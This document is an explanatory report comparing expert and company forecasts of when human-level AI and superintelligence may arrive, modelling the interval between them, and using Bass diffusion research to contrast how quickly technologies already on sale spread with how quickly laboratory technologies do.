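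The panel expects some impressive systems long before AGI. The research organization METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can finish, based on the time a human expert would need. The median LEAP expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model will succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups therefore expect about two decades between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly everything in every office job. Readers who think the first will quickly lead to the second may still agree with the panel about the next few years.

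Leaders in AI safety gave much earlier dates in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. They estimated the year in which there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the AI Impacts survey, they were asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The median answer was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, five years before the LEAP experts' median. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

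These dates include the time needed to develop capable robots, because well over 10% of jobs involve manual work. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer. The group's forecasts have probably also shifted earlier since February. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people in the AI safety community used to think the most extreme danger from superintelligence was perhaps a decade away, but by November they were worried about the next few years.

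Cybernews questioned its 103 researchers in the first nine days of October. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These groups make up 66% of respondents, so the median respondent expected AGI by 2031 at the latest. Yet 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, since anyone who thinks that AGI exists should not be waiting for one.

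The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about what the world will look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, gives no date for AGI. Respondents were split over who will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, with 46% expecting only a few actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other organizations.

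The table lists the main results since 2012. The last column gives the year when the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%, except in the final row.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 people in four expert groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050, depending on the group |
| 2016 | 352 authors, two venues | HLMI | 2061 |
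| Late 2019 | 296 authors, same two venues | Machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 authors, same two venues | HLMI | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors, six venues | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors, same six venues | HLMI | 2042 |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | AI that could automate over 90% of jobs, including manual ones | 2033 |
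| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI on sale, for non-physical work | 2050 if before 2100 (about 2057 overall) |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Median answer: three to five years away |

### Forecasts by company leaders

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI sooner than either the safety leaders or the LEAP panel. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *"It's Soon"*, that Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, expects it within two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. Hassabis added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see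 whether it can derive general relativity.

Shane Legg uses a separate term, "Minimal AGI", for a lower threshold. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on November 25 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%. The two men may therefore agree about the technology even though Legg's date is a year or two earlier.

The median LEAP expert gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it does not arrive this century. Hassabis expects a system that is at least as general to arrive a decade earlier. Differences in wording probably don't explain this gap.

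### Why the dates differ

Definitions can shift a forecast by decades, as the 56-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor shows. They probably also explain part of the difference between Müller and Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 results and the later dates AI Impacts obtained in 2016. But those surveys also reached different people, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to definitions.

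The safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts'. The safety leaders were forecasting AI that can do manual jobs and costs less than human workers. LEAP required neither, so on those points its date should have been the earlier one. But LEAP also required that the system be on sale and that most panelists agree it is AGI, which would make its date later. Agreement could take a while, given how the Cybernews respondents disagreed about systems they could already use. Even if these two requirements added five years, the gap would still be 12 years, or about 19 with LEAP's unconditional date. The timing of the surveys doesn't explain the gap either, since LEAP asked its questions two or three months later and got the later date.

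Most of that gap must then come from who answered. People who think AGI is near have more reason to make a career of working on its dangers than people who think it is a century away, so the organizers of a summit on existential risk mainly invite people who expect it soon. Their answers are also less independent than a sample of 59 would suggest, because many of them read and discuss the same arguments. Mother Jones describes the wider community as a small world in which two of the most prominent people are married to each other.

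Selection doesn't always have such a large effect. When Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question, the medians fell within ten years of each other, even though one group was AGI enthusiasts and another was highly cited authors. LEAP's superforecasters and experts differ by only three years. But Asian and North American respondents differed by 44 years in 2016, so a survey's date can depend heavily on where its respondents come from.

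Selection may also explain why LEAP's date is later than the one AI Impacts obtained in December 2024, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most respects and its survey followed 16 more months of rapid progress. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more skeptical than researchers who publish machine learning papers. However, the surveys also differ in how their questions were asked, and the AI Impacts date assumes that science continues undisrupted. Giving the LEAP question to a sample of researchers who publish machine learning papers would show how much of the difference is due to the panel.

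The surveys show that the groups differ, but not why they differ or which is right. Safety leaders may predict earlier dates because they have spent years studying the question, while many researchers have barely considered it. They may also have chosen their work because they already expected human-level AI to arrive early.

The effect of incentives is even harder to isolate. Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates because investors pay for the prospect of AGI. Safety organizations may find it easier to raise money when the danger seems close, and academics risk looking foolish if they predict a revolution that doesn't happen. But company leaders also see unreleased models, and they took their jobs partly because they believed in the technology. A difference between Hassabis's forecast and a professor's may therefore reflect incentives, information and temperament.

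Still, some evidence suggests that money is not the main cause of early dates. The safety leaders gave 2033, and many of them work for nonprofits with no product to sell. Todd found that over 18 months company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while researchers and superforecasters were too pessimistic. This is consistent with leaders' inside knowledge influencing their forecasts more than salesmanship did, at least over short periods. It is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts, because a founder can promise a date several years away and revise it before anyone can check. Anonymous surveys of staff at the same companies would help somewhat, because employees share much of the leaders' information and gain less from impressing investors.

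The effect of the fieldwork date is the easiest to measure. AI Impacts used the same question and venues in October 2023 and December 2024, and the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier in those 14 months. At that rate, two more years would bring it to about 2033, the safety leaders' date. If researchers' forecasts have moved that quickly, much of their apparent disagreement with the safety leaders comes from the age of the AI Impacts data.

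LEAP gives a reason to doubt it. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, it asked the same people how important AI will be to society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. However, the scale measures AI's impact, not when AGI will arrive, so a person could move their AGI forecast several years earlier and hardly change their answer.

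Forecasts in the AI Impacts series could shift faster than this even if few researchers were revising theirs. AI research has grown quickly, and each new list of authors includes people who entered the field after ChatGPT and may have always expected rapid progress. AI Impacts could separate the two effects by using the method Zhang's team used and asking its 2023 respondents for their dates again. It could then measure how far their forecasts had moved and attribute the rest of the shift to newcomers.

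## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Most surveys cover only the arrival of human-level AI. To get a date for superintelligence from them, a forecaster has to add the time between the first human-level system and the first one that greatly surpasses people. Few surveys have included a question about this interval, and the answers vary more than those about human-level AI, so the choice of interval can matter more than the choice of starting date.

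### The 2012–2013 answers

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most professions as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10% and 75%, respectively. The interval starts and ends when each kind of machine first exists, not when it is put to use.

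A simple model comes close to both numbers. If the wait from human-level AI to superintelligence follows an exponential distribution with a median of 15 years, the chance of arrival is 8.8% within 2 years and 75% within 30. Under this model, the chance that superintelligence arrives in any given year, if it has not arrived already, stays at about 4.5%. Someone who expected human-level AI to set off a rapid chain of self-improvement would instead put most of the probability in the first few years.

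The same model can be fitted to each of the survey's four groups. In the table, the implied interval is the median of the exponential curve that matches a group's 30-year answer. The last column adds this interval to the group's median date for human-level AI.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied interval | Human-level AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 9 years | 2040 | 2049 |
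| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 10% | 60% | 23 years | 2048 | 2071 |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 26 years | 2050 | 2076 |
| Highly cited authors | 5% | 50% | 30 years | 2050 | 2080 |
| Everyone | 10% | 75% | 15 years | 2040 | 2055 |

The four groups' dates for human-level AI fall within ten years of each other, but their dates for superintelligence are spread over 31 years, so most of the disagreement is about how long superintelligence will take to follow human-level AI. The overall figure of 75% in the table was raised by the people at the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and no other group went above 60%.

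Unlike the medians, the mean answers imply a yearly chance that falls over time, from about 10% in the first 2 years to less than 3% afterwards. The means were 19% within 2 years and 62% within 30, whereas a constant yearly chance that reached 62% in 30 years would reach only 6% in 2. The falling chance would arise if some respondents expected a very fast jump and others expected a long wait or no superintelligence at all. A constant yearly chance therefore summarizes the median answers well, but it may not describe what any one respondent believed.

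The wording of the questions may have lengthened the interval. For human-level AI, Müller and Bostrom gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, but for superintelligence they gave the years and asked for probabilities. The second format produced later dates in every AI Impacts round up to 2023. If the same effect applied here, respondents would have given a shorter interval when asked to name a year. On the other hand, the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and two of the groups had attended conferences that he or Müller had organized. People who took the idea seriously may have been more willing to reply.

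### Adding two waits

The sums in the table rest on an assumption, because medians add exactly only when the two waits move together perfectly. Suppose that human-level AI and the step from there to superintelligence each have an exponential wait with a median of 15 years. If a long first wait always comes with an equally long second one, the median total is 30 years. If the waits are independent, the chance that both are over within *t* years is

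1 − 2^(−*t*/15) × (1 + *t* ln 2 / 15),

which reaches 50% after about 36 years. The total is later than 30 because exponential waits have long tails. A very long wait in either stage delays the total by decades, and a very short wait in the other can make up for only a few years of that.

The two waits are probably somewhat correlated. Both stages draw on the same supply of chips, money and researchers, and a war or a strict treaty would slow both. If today's methods reach human level quickly, that is also some evidence that they will keep working beyond it. But the correlation is far from perfect, and the later human-level AI arrives, the more hardware will be available to run it, which could shorten the second wait. A median a few years above 30 is therefore a reasonable estimate in this example.

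The assumption about how the two waits are related affects early dates much more than the median. The chance that both stages finish within ten years is 8% if the waits are independent and 21% if they are perfectly correlated. A government that assumed independence when the waits were perfectly correlated would badly underestimate the chance of superintelligence in the next decade, even though its median date would be off by only six years.

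A more basic difficulty is that Müller and Bostrom's 15-year interval starts from a much lower bar than the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. A machine that meets the AI Impacts definition would already have covered much of the distance to superintelligence, so adding 15 years to the AI Impacts date of 2042 would count that distance twice.

An older survey gives some idea of how large the distance might be. In 2009, according to Müller and Bostrom, Baum and the two Goertzels surveyed 21 people, who gave even odds that AI could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Forecasters have used "human-level" to describe abilities about as far apart as these.

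Under some definitions, superintelligence could arrive before HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every kind of physical work, including plumbing and nursing, at a lower cost than human workers. Superintelligence, as most people define it, only has to excel in intellectual fields. A laboratory could therefore build a system that outperforms every living scientist while robots are still too clumsy or too expensive to replace plumbers.

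### Other questions about superintelligence

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, avoided the problem by asking directly when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his one-question survey in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are honored for long and significant contributions to the field. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and offered four answers. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

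Most fellows therefore did not expect superintelligence before 2041, but the poll shows little about how much later they expected it. Someone who expected it in 2042 and someone who expected it in 2500 would both have chosen "more than 25 years." So would the highly cited authors in the table above, whose answers add up to about 2080. So the two surveys are compatible, although readers could easily take one as predicting superintelligence this century and the other as dismissing it.

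AI Impacts has asked questions much like Müller and Bostrom's. In its 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of this within 30 years. An exponential curve that reaches 60% at 30 years has a median of 23 years. This is longer than Müller and Bostrom's 15 years, although the AI Impacts interval starts from more capable machines. Its end point is also higher, since the machines have to be vastly better than humans at all professions, not just most.

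Respondents to the 2022 survey also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those asked, 54% thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016.

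The two sets of answers seem hard to reconcile. With progress ten times faster, 30 years of work would take three, so someone who accepts the argument should expect superintelligence soon after the loop begins. The answers could still be consistent, because the argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research and development, not just that they are able to. Respondents may think that HLMI could exist for years before laboratories hand over most of their research to it, or that the work would still have to wait for slow experiments. They may also have considered each question only briefly and not compared their answers.

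Cybernews asked about superintelligence in an October 2026 poll, defining it as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech reports that 5.9% of respondents thought it already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% expected it to take more than 25 years. The other 60.8% were divided among the remaining answers, so we can't determine the median from these figures.

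The percentages correspond to 6, 13 and 21 people out of 102. Even with a random sample, the 20.6% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction, and there is no reason to think this sample was random. Cybernews, a news site, gathered it online. Respondents only needed to have contributed to a paper or preprint on AI or machine learning, and 43.7% of them were in Europe, while most of the leading companies are elsewhere.

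In the Cybernews poll, 23 people said that AGI exists and only 6 said that superintelligence does, so at least 17 must believe that the interval between the two has already begun. For them, a date for superintelligence is a forecast only of that interval. If Cybernews published their answers separately, they would provide a small but direct measure of how long people expect the interval to last, which other surveys can only infer.

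The respondents also saw the step to superintelligence as harder than the step to AGI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, 69.6% thought that superintelligence requires a fundamental breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. Yet 26.2% said that AI can already speed up its own development with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. At least 21 people must therefore believe that self-improvement has started but has not yet produced a superintelligence, so they evidently do not expect superintelligence to follow immediately from self-improvement.

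### Why the interval might be short

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up their existing systems, find a new approach to AI, organize large numbers of AI agents into a collective, or let AI improve itself. They could follow these routes at the same time.

The case for scaling starts from the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Over the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third of what it was the year before. Together, these factors multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would increase effective compute ten billion times.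 A company could then run more copies of a model than there are people for every copy it can run today.

At these rates, the length of the interval depends on how much more effective compute a superintelligence needs than the first AGI. If it needs a thousand times more, the interval is 3 years at the current rate, and if it needs a million times more, the interval is 6 years. The 15-year interval implied by Müller and Bostrom's survey would require a factor of 10^15 or much slower growth. Nobody knows the true factor, and no amount of scaling may be enough. But respondents in 2012 had not seen a decade of growth at this speed, and those who expected hardware to improve at its traditional pace would have had good reason to give long intervals.

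Running many fast copies of an AGI could lead to superintelligence without a smarter model. A company that has just trained an AGI has enough hardware to run a great many copies, because training takes far more computing power than running a single copy. The copies do not sleep, and they can work faster than people if the company gives them more hardware. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, so a large enough collective of AGIs might come close to it soon after the first AGI exists. That depends on how well the copies cooperate. Thousands of copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and ten thousand copies of a system with a median human's ability would not make a team of specialists. But the first AGI will probably already have specialist skills in many fields, so lack of expertise is a weaker objection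 to a collective of AGIs than to one of ordinary people.

Self-improvement could shorten the interval the most. Suppose superintelligence requires ten doublings of some measure of ability, and the first takes a year. If every doubling takes a year, the process takes 10 years. If AI's contribution to research halves the time with each doubling, it takes just under 2 years. If instead each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first, it takes 26 years. The interval could therefore be months or years, or it could be decades, depending on small differences in how fast the problems get harder relative to how fast the researchers get better.

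The version in which the doubling time keeps halving is called hyperbolic growth. Taken literally, it would produce infinitely many doublings in 2 years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of some kind to bend the curve into an S shape long before then. They say it is unknown when these limits would take effect, so the curve could bend before or after superintelligence arrives.

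### Why it might be long

Effective compute cannot keep growing at its present rate for very long, because part of the growth comes from rising spending. If annual spending started at $100 billion and grew 2.5-fold every year, it would exceed $900 trillion after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. Most of the spending buys chips, which need electricity, so the time it takes to build power plants and grid connections would limit growth even if a company had unlimited money. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the overall trend will last until at least the end of this decade, partly because of large investments in energy already under way.

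If investment stopped growing, the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence would be longer, but still not very long. Better chips and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold decline, a system that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. However, more capable models may need much more computing power for each task, which would offset some of the savings.

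Data is another possible limit. Current models learned much of what they know from human-written text, and developers may run out of good text. Genewein and colleagues think that systems could overcome a shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own experience, in simulations and in the real world. This is more plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, than for medicine or politics, where a system with superhuman ideas would have to wait years to find out which of them were right.

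The same delay affects research in general. If a tenth of the work in a project is experiments that AI cannot speed up, even instantaneous thinking would make the project only ten times faster. Thinking a hundred times faster than a person would make it about nine times faster. This limit is severe for drug trials and building chip factories. In AI research the experiments run on computers, so researchers wait for hardware rather than for cells to grow, and they can often learn something from smaller, cheaper tests. A superintelligence that only has to outperform people at computer-based research could therefore arrive well before one that has to outperform them at biology.

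Finally, progress may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Most of the Cybernews respondents believe this. A constant yearly chance best describes an interval that depends on a breakthrough, since the idea could come in any year and there is no steady trend to extrapolate. By the definition of the second interval, human researchers will have AI of at least human level to help them find the breakthrough, which weakens the argument for a long interval.

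On balance, these limits are a better reason to doubt an interval of weeks than to expect one of several decades. A 30-year wait would require effective compute to grow much more slowly than it has, or a missing idea that millions of AI researchers could not find. Both are possible, and the highly cited researchers who answered in 2013 may have had something similar in mind. Their answers still circulate unchanged, but the reasons to expect a shorter interval have grown stronger since then.

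### Forecasts of superintelligence in 2026

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and are scored for accuracy, asks how many months will pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that only has to answer questions. A system counts as weak AGI if it passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam, which is a far lower bar than doing most people's jobs. The forecasts therefore cover a longer stretch of progress than the interval in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so it would be a mistake to add them to a survey date for HLMI.

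Other forecasters give a date for very advanced AI without using a survey's definition of human level. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reports that experts brought their dates forward in November because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That is five years before the date the AI safety leaders gave in February for AI able to automate 90% of jobs. The two forecasts can both be right if superhuman AI arrives before capable robots.

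Like "AGI", "superintelligence" needs careful definition. Mowshowitz writes of a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, by which he means AI that can fully automate AI research or perhaps do all digital tasks. He distinguishes this from "full superintelligence" and worries that some people have begun to expect the latter in 2027. The AI Futures Project expects fully automated AI research in 2027 and thinks the step from there to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything could take less than a year. Someone who accepts 2027 for automated AI research but thinks that experiments will slow the next step could reasonably put full superintelligence in the 2030s.

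## Why technologies already in use spread faster than laboratory ones

The argument for earlier dates depends partly on the claim that technologies already in use spread faster than those still in the laboratory. They do, by a large margin, both because a product on sale has already cleared obstacles that a laboratory technology still faces and because researchers who measure adoption mostly study products that succeeded. Neither cause makes it easier to invent something new, so the claim supports an earlier date for superintelligence in the laboratory only if developers can build it from technologies that people already use.

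### The S-curve and the Bass model

The number of people using a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when few non-users remain. In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this shape to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States. He described each region's curve by the date when farmers began planting hybrids, the speed at which they switched, and the share of land they eventually planted. Farmers switched faster where hybrids raised their profits more. Parts of the South began years after Iowa, largely because farmers there had to wait for breeders to develop varieties suited to local conditions, and breeders served the most profitable markets first.

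Five years later, the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted adopters into five groups by how early they start: innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Innovators are the first 2.5% of eventual users, and half have adopted once the early majority has joined. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) describe different explanations for the S shape in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* In "epidemic" models, people lack information about the technology and adopt it after hearing about it from others. In "probit" models, firms differ in their aims and skills, and each adopts when it makes sense to do so.

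The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the most widely used equation for the curve in 1969. It combines independent decisions with imitation:

f(*t*) / (1 − F(*t*)) = *p* + *q*F(*t*)

Here F(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, and f(*t*) is the rate at which they are adopting. The left side is therefore the rate at which people who have not adopted yet do so. It starts at *p*, because at first people can only decide on their own, and it rises toward *p* + *q* as they see more and more others using the product. Solving the equation gives

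F(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)),

and the number of new adopters per year is highest at

*t*\* = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*).

Sales grow each year until *t*\* as word of mouth brings in more buyers, then fall because too few people are left to persuade. If *q* is smaller than *p*, sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on. *The Bass Model*, a technical note on marketing, describes this pattern for blockbuster movies.

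*Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) reports that an analysis of 213 applications of the model found average values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With these values, people who have not yet adopted the product do so at a rate of 3% a year at the start and 22% a year once half of the eventual users have it. Adoption is fastest after about 6.2 years (ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41), when 46% of eventual users have adopted. After ten years, 81% have.

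Six years is optimistic for most products. Kohli and colleagues studied 32 American household products, from the vacuum cleaner to the cellular phone. Sales of 28 had peaked, on average 19.6 years after launch. Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging *p* and *q* across very different products. Their averages, 0.0076 and 0.276, give a *t*\* of 12.7 years. But more than half of that average *p* comes from the electric knife and the trash compactor, whose sales peaked within three years. The medians, about 0.0015 and 0.28, give nearly 19 years, which is close to the observed average.

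Researchers usually start the model in the year when sales reach 1–3% of their peak, so a product can be on sale for years and still be at *t* = 0. The patent for the modern zipper dates from 1913, for example, and people were trying to sell zippers long before sales took off in the 1930s. The six-year figure therefore applies only if "already in use" means more than "already on sale".

### What a laboratory technology still has to pass

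Before a laboratory technology can spread, it has to work reliably outside the laboratory. Someone then has to manufacture it at scale, lower its cost and get permission to sell it, and customers need the equipment and skills to use it. Solar power took more than a century to complete these steps. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect in the late 1870s, but Bell Laboratories didn't make the first practical silicon cell until 1954. Gross and colleagues date the start of the German market for grid-connected solar power to 1991, and the country's installed capacity reached a fifth of its later level in 2009.

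Manufacturing is slow for products that need new kinds of factory. Kohli and colleagues give the example of chip fabrication, where producers need time to reach steady output of acceptable quality. Small inventors may lack the money to promote a product, and large companies may hold one back because it would compete with their existing products. Customers may also wait for the price to fall and the quality to rise.

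Regulation can hold back a finished technology. From 1975 to 1990, a European rule restricted the use of gas for generating electricity, so British power companies had few reasons to build efficient gas turbines. After the rule ended, the turbines took only five years to reach a fifth of their peak capacity. The law caused both the delay and the later speed, because the technology had matured while the rule was in force, with large turbines already on sale in Japan and France by 1970.

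Complementary products and habits are harder for one company to control. Mobile phones need transmission towers, and video recorders need tapes. The dishwasher, which needed special soap and a change in how families divided their chores, took 23 years to go from invention to launch and another 49 to reach peak sales. The International Energy Agency (IEA) points out that even proven building technologies sell poorly when landlords would pay for them and tenants would get the savings. In the same commentary, the IEA says that the prospects of small nuclear reactors will depend on whether communities welcome them.

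The first version on sale is also usually poor. Agarwal and Bayus argue in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002) that sales stay low because early products are primitive, and rise when new firms enter and improve them. In all 30 of the market-creating innovations they examined, the number of competitors rose before sales surged, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* Price mattered less than is often assumed, and sales of turbojet engines grew even as the engines became more expensive. New competitors also bring distributors and infrastructure, as carmakers did with roads and gas stations.

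A technology has to pass every one of these tests, so its overall odds can be poor even when its odds on each test are good. With five tests and an 87% chance of passing each one, given that it passed those before, its chance of passing all five is 0.87^5, or about 50%. In *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1996) gives the chance that a research project pays off as the product of three probabilities: that the project succeeds technically, that a technically successful project goes on sale, and that a product on sale makes money.

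### Measured intervals

Researchers have timed parts of this path, but their results are easy to misuse because each study measures the time between different events.

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, measured the time between an academic discovery and the first product or process based on it. He asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about innovations their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985. Without academic research, about 11% of the new products would have appeared at least a year later or not at all. For these products and the corresponding processes, the average lag from the last discovery the firm needed was about seven years. The lag tended to be longer in larger firms, by almost four years for every extra $10 billion in annual sales.

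His design may understate the lag, because he counted only research from the 15 years before an innovation and so excluded longer lags. If true lags followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years, those shorter than 15 years would average 6.3 years, which is less than he found. An earlier study without the cap found an average of 7.2 years for university-based innovations from 1953 to 1973, which suggests that the cap did not distort his result much. But both averages cover only discoveries that led to a product.

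Kohli and colleagues measured the time from a product's last patent before launch to the start of substantial sales. This gap averaged 8.3 years and ranged from less than a year for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher. It was no shorter for recent products than for old ones. It had a correlation of 0.68 with the time from launch to peak sales, so products that were slow to reach the market usually spread slowly afterwards too. This makes sense if high prices, missing infrastructure and unfamiliar habits continue to hold a product back after launch.

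After a product first goes on sale, its sales can stay low for years before they take off. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists when this period began and ended in 30 American markets. Its median length was 10 years and its mean almost 14. It lasted two years for the compact disc player and 37 for the electric blanket. Companies sold personal computers for eight years before 1982, when annual sales nearly quadrupled to more than 3 million. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) gives a shorter average of six years for the more recent household products in its sample.

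Gross and colleagues followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory test toward widespread use, which they defined as 20% of the peak number in use. All but the LED light had reached that point. The flat-screen LCD television was the fastest, taking 20 years, and the car was the slowest, taking 69. The car took so long partly because of the definition. Americans kept buying more cars throughout the twentieth century, and the number in use did not reach 20% of its peak of 258 million vehicles until 1954. The definition can also make technologies whose use is still growing seem to spread faster than they do, because they can pass 20% of today's level long before they reach 20% of their eventual peak.

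| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield (1991) | Last academic finding needed | First sale or use | Mean 7 years, capped at 15 |
| Kohli and colleagues | Last patent before launch | Substantial sales | Mean 8.3 years, median 7 |
| Kohli and colleagues | Substantial sales | Peak sales | Mean 19.6 years |
| Bayus and colleagues | First sale | Sales takeoff | Median 10 years, mean 14 |
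| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory test | First sale | Median 18 years |
| Gross and colleagues | First sale | 20% of peak use | Median 18 years |
| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years |

Other cases fall in the same range or take longer. Maryland Smith Research (2018) reports that genetically modified seeds went on sale in 1995, 18 years after the scientific breakthrough behind them. According to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020), the IEA projected that long-haul electric trucks, carbon capture and other young energy technologies would take between 18 and more than 100 years to go from the first prototype to 1% of the market in the leading country.

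Gross's team found that a technology typically takes 18 years to reach widespread use after it first goes on sale, and 32 years after it first works in a laboratory. The team deliberately left out technologies that failed, so neither figure accounts for the chance that a technology never becomes widely used.

### Adding the chance of failure

A simple example includes the failures. Suppose that a laboratory technology has a 50% chance of ever reaching the market. If it does, the wait is exponential with a mean of 15 years, and it then spreads at the average Bass rates. To reach its fastest adoption within 20 years, it has to launch within 20 − 6.2 = 13.8 years. The chance of that is

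0.5 × (1 − e^(−13.8/15)) ≈ 30%.

A product that is just starting its Bass curve gets there in about six years.

The calculation also shows how much each cause contributes to the difference. If the laboratory technology were certain to reach the market, its chance within 20 years would be 60%. The remaining stages therefore lower its chance by 40 percentage points, and the risk of failure lowers it by another 30. Within 10 years the chance is only 11%, mainly because there is so little time to launch. Within 40 years it is 45%, and the risk of failure accounts for almost all of the remaining gap. The chance never exceeds 50%, even with no deadline.

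The 50% is an assumption, but it has some basis in data. *Appropriability and the timing of innovation* (Dechenaux, Goldfarb et al., 2003) cites a survey of businesses that license university inventions. Half of the attempts to turn these inventions into products failed, and 47% of the failures had technical causes. Slightly more than a quarter of all attempts therefore failed for other reasons, such as a lack of demand. Most of the inventions were no more than laboratory prototypes when licensed, but companies had at least thought them worth paying for, so an average laboratory idea presumably has a lower chance of success.

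Technical success alone can be fairly common. At one drug laboratory that Mansfield studied in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers met the technical goals of 76% of 79 projects, close to the 81% they had expected. But they were poor at predicting which projects would fail, and they were overconfident about those that required medium or large advances. Forecasts of how long the work would take were much worse. Projects took 1.6 times as long as planned at a maker of prescription drugs and almost three times as long at a maker of over-the-counter ones. If the 15-year wait in the example were a developer's own estimate and the true wait were 1.6 times as long, the chance within 20 years would fall from 30% to about 22%.

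The six-year figure for the product on sale is more doubtful than the 30%. If adoption instead took the 19.6 years that household products actually took, a product at the start of its curve would only just reach its peak in time, and the laboratory technology would have a chance of about 1%. The product in use is far ahead either way, but the comparison of six years with 30% is not a measured fact.

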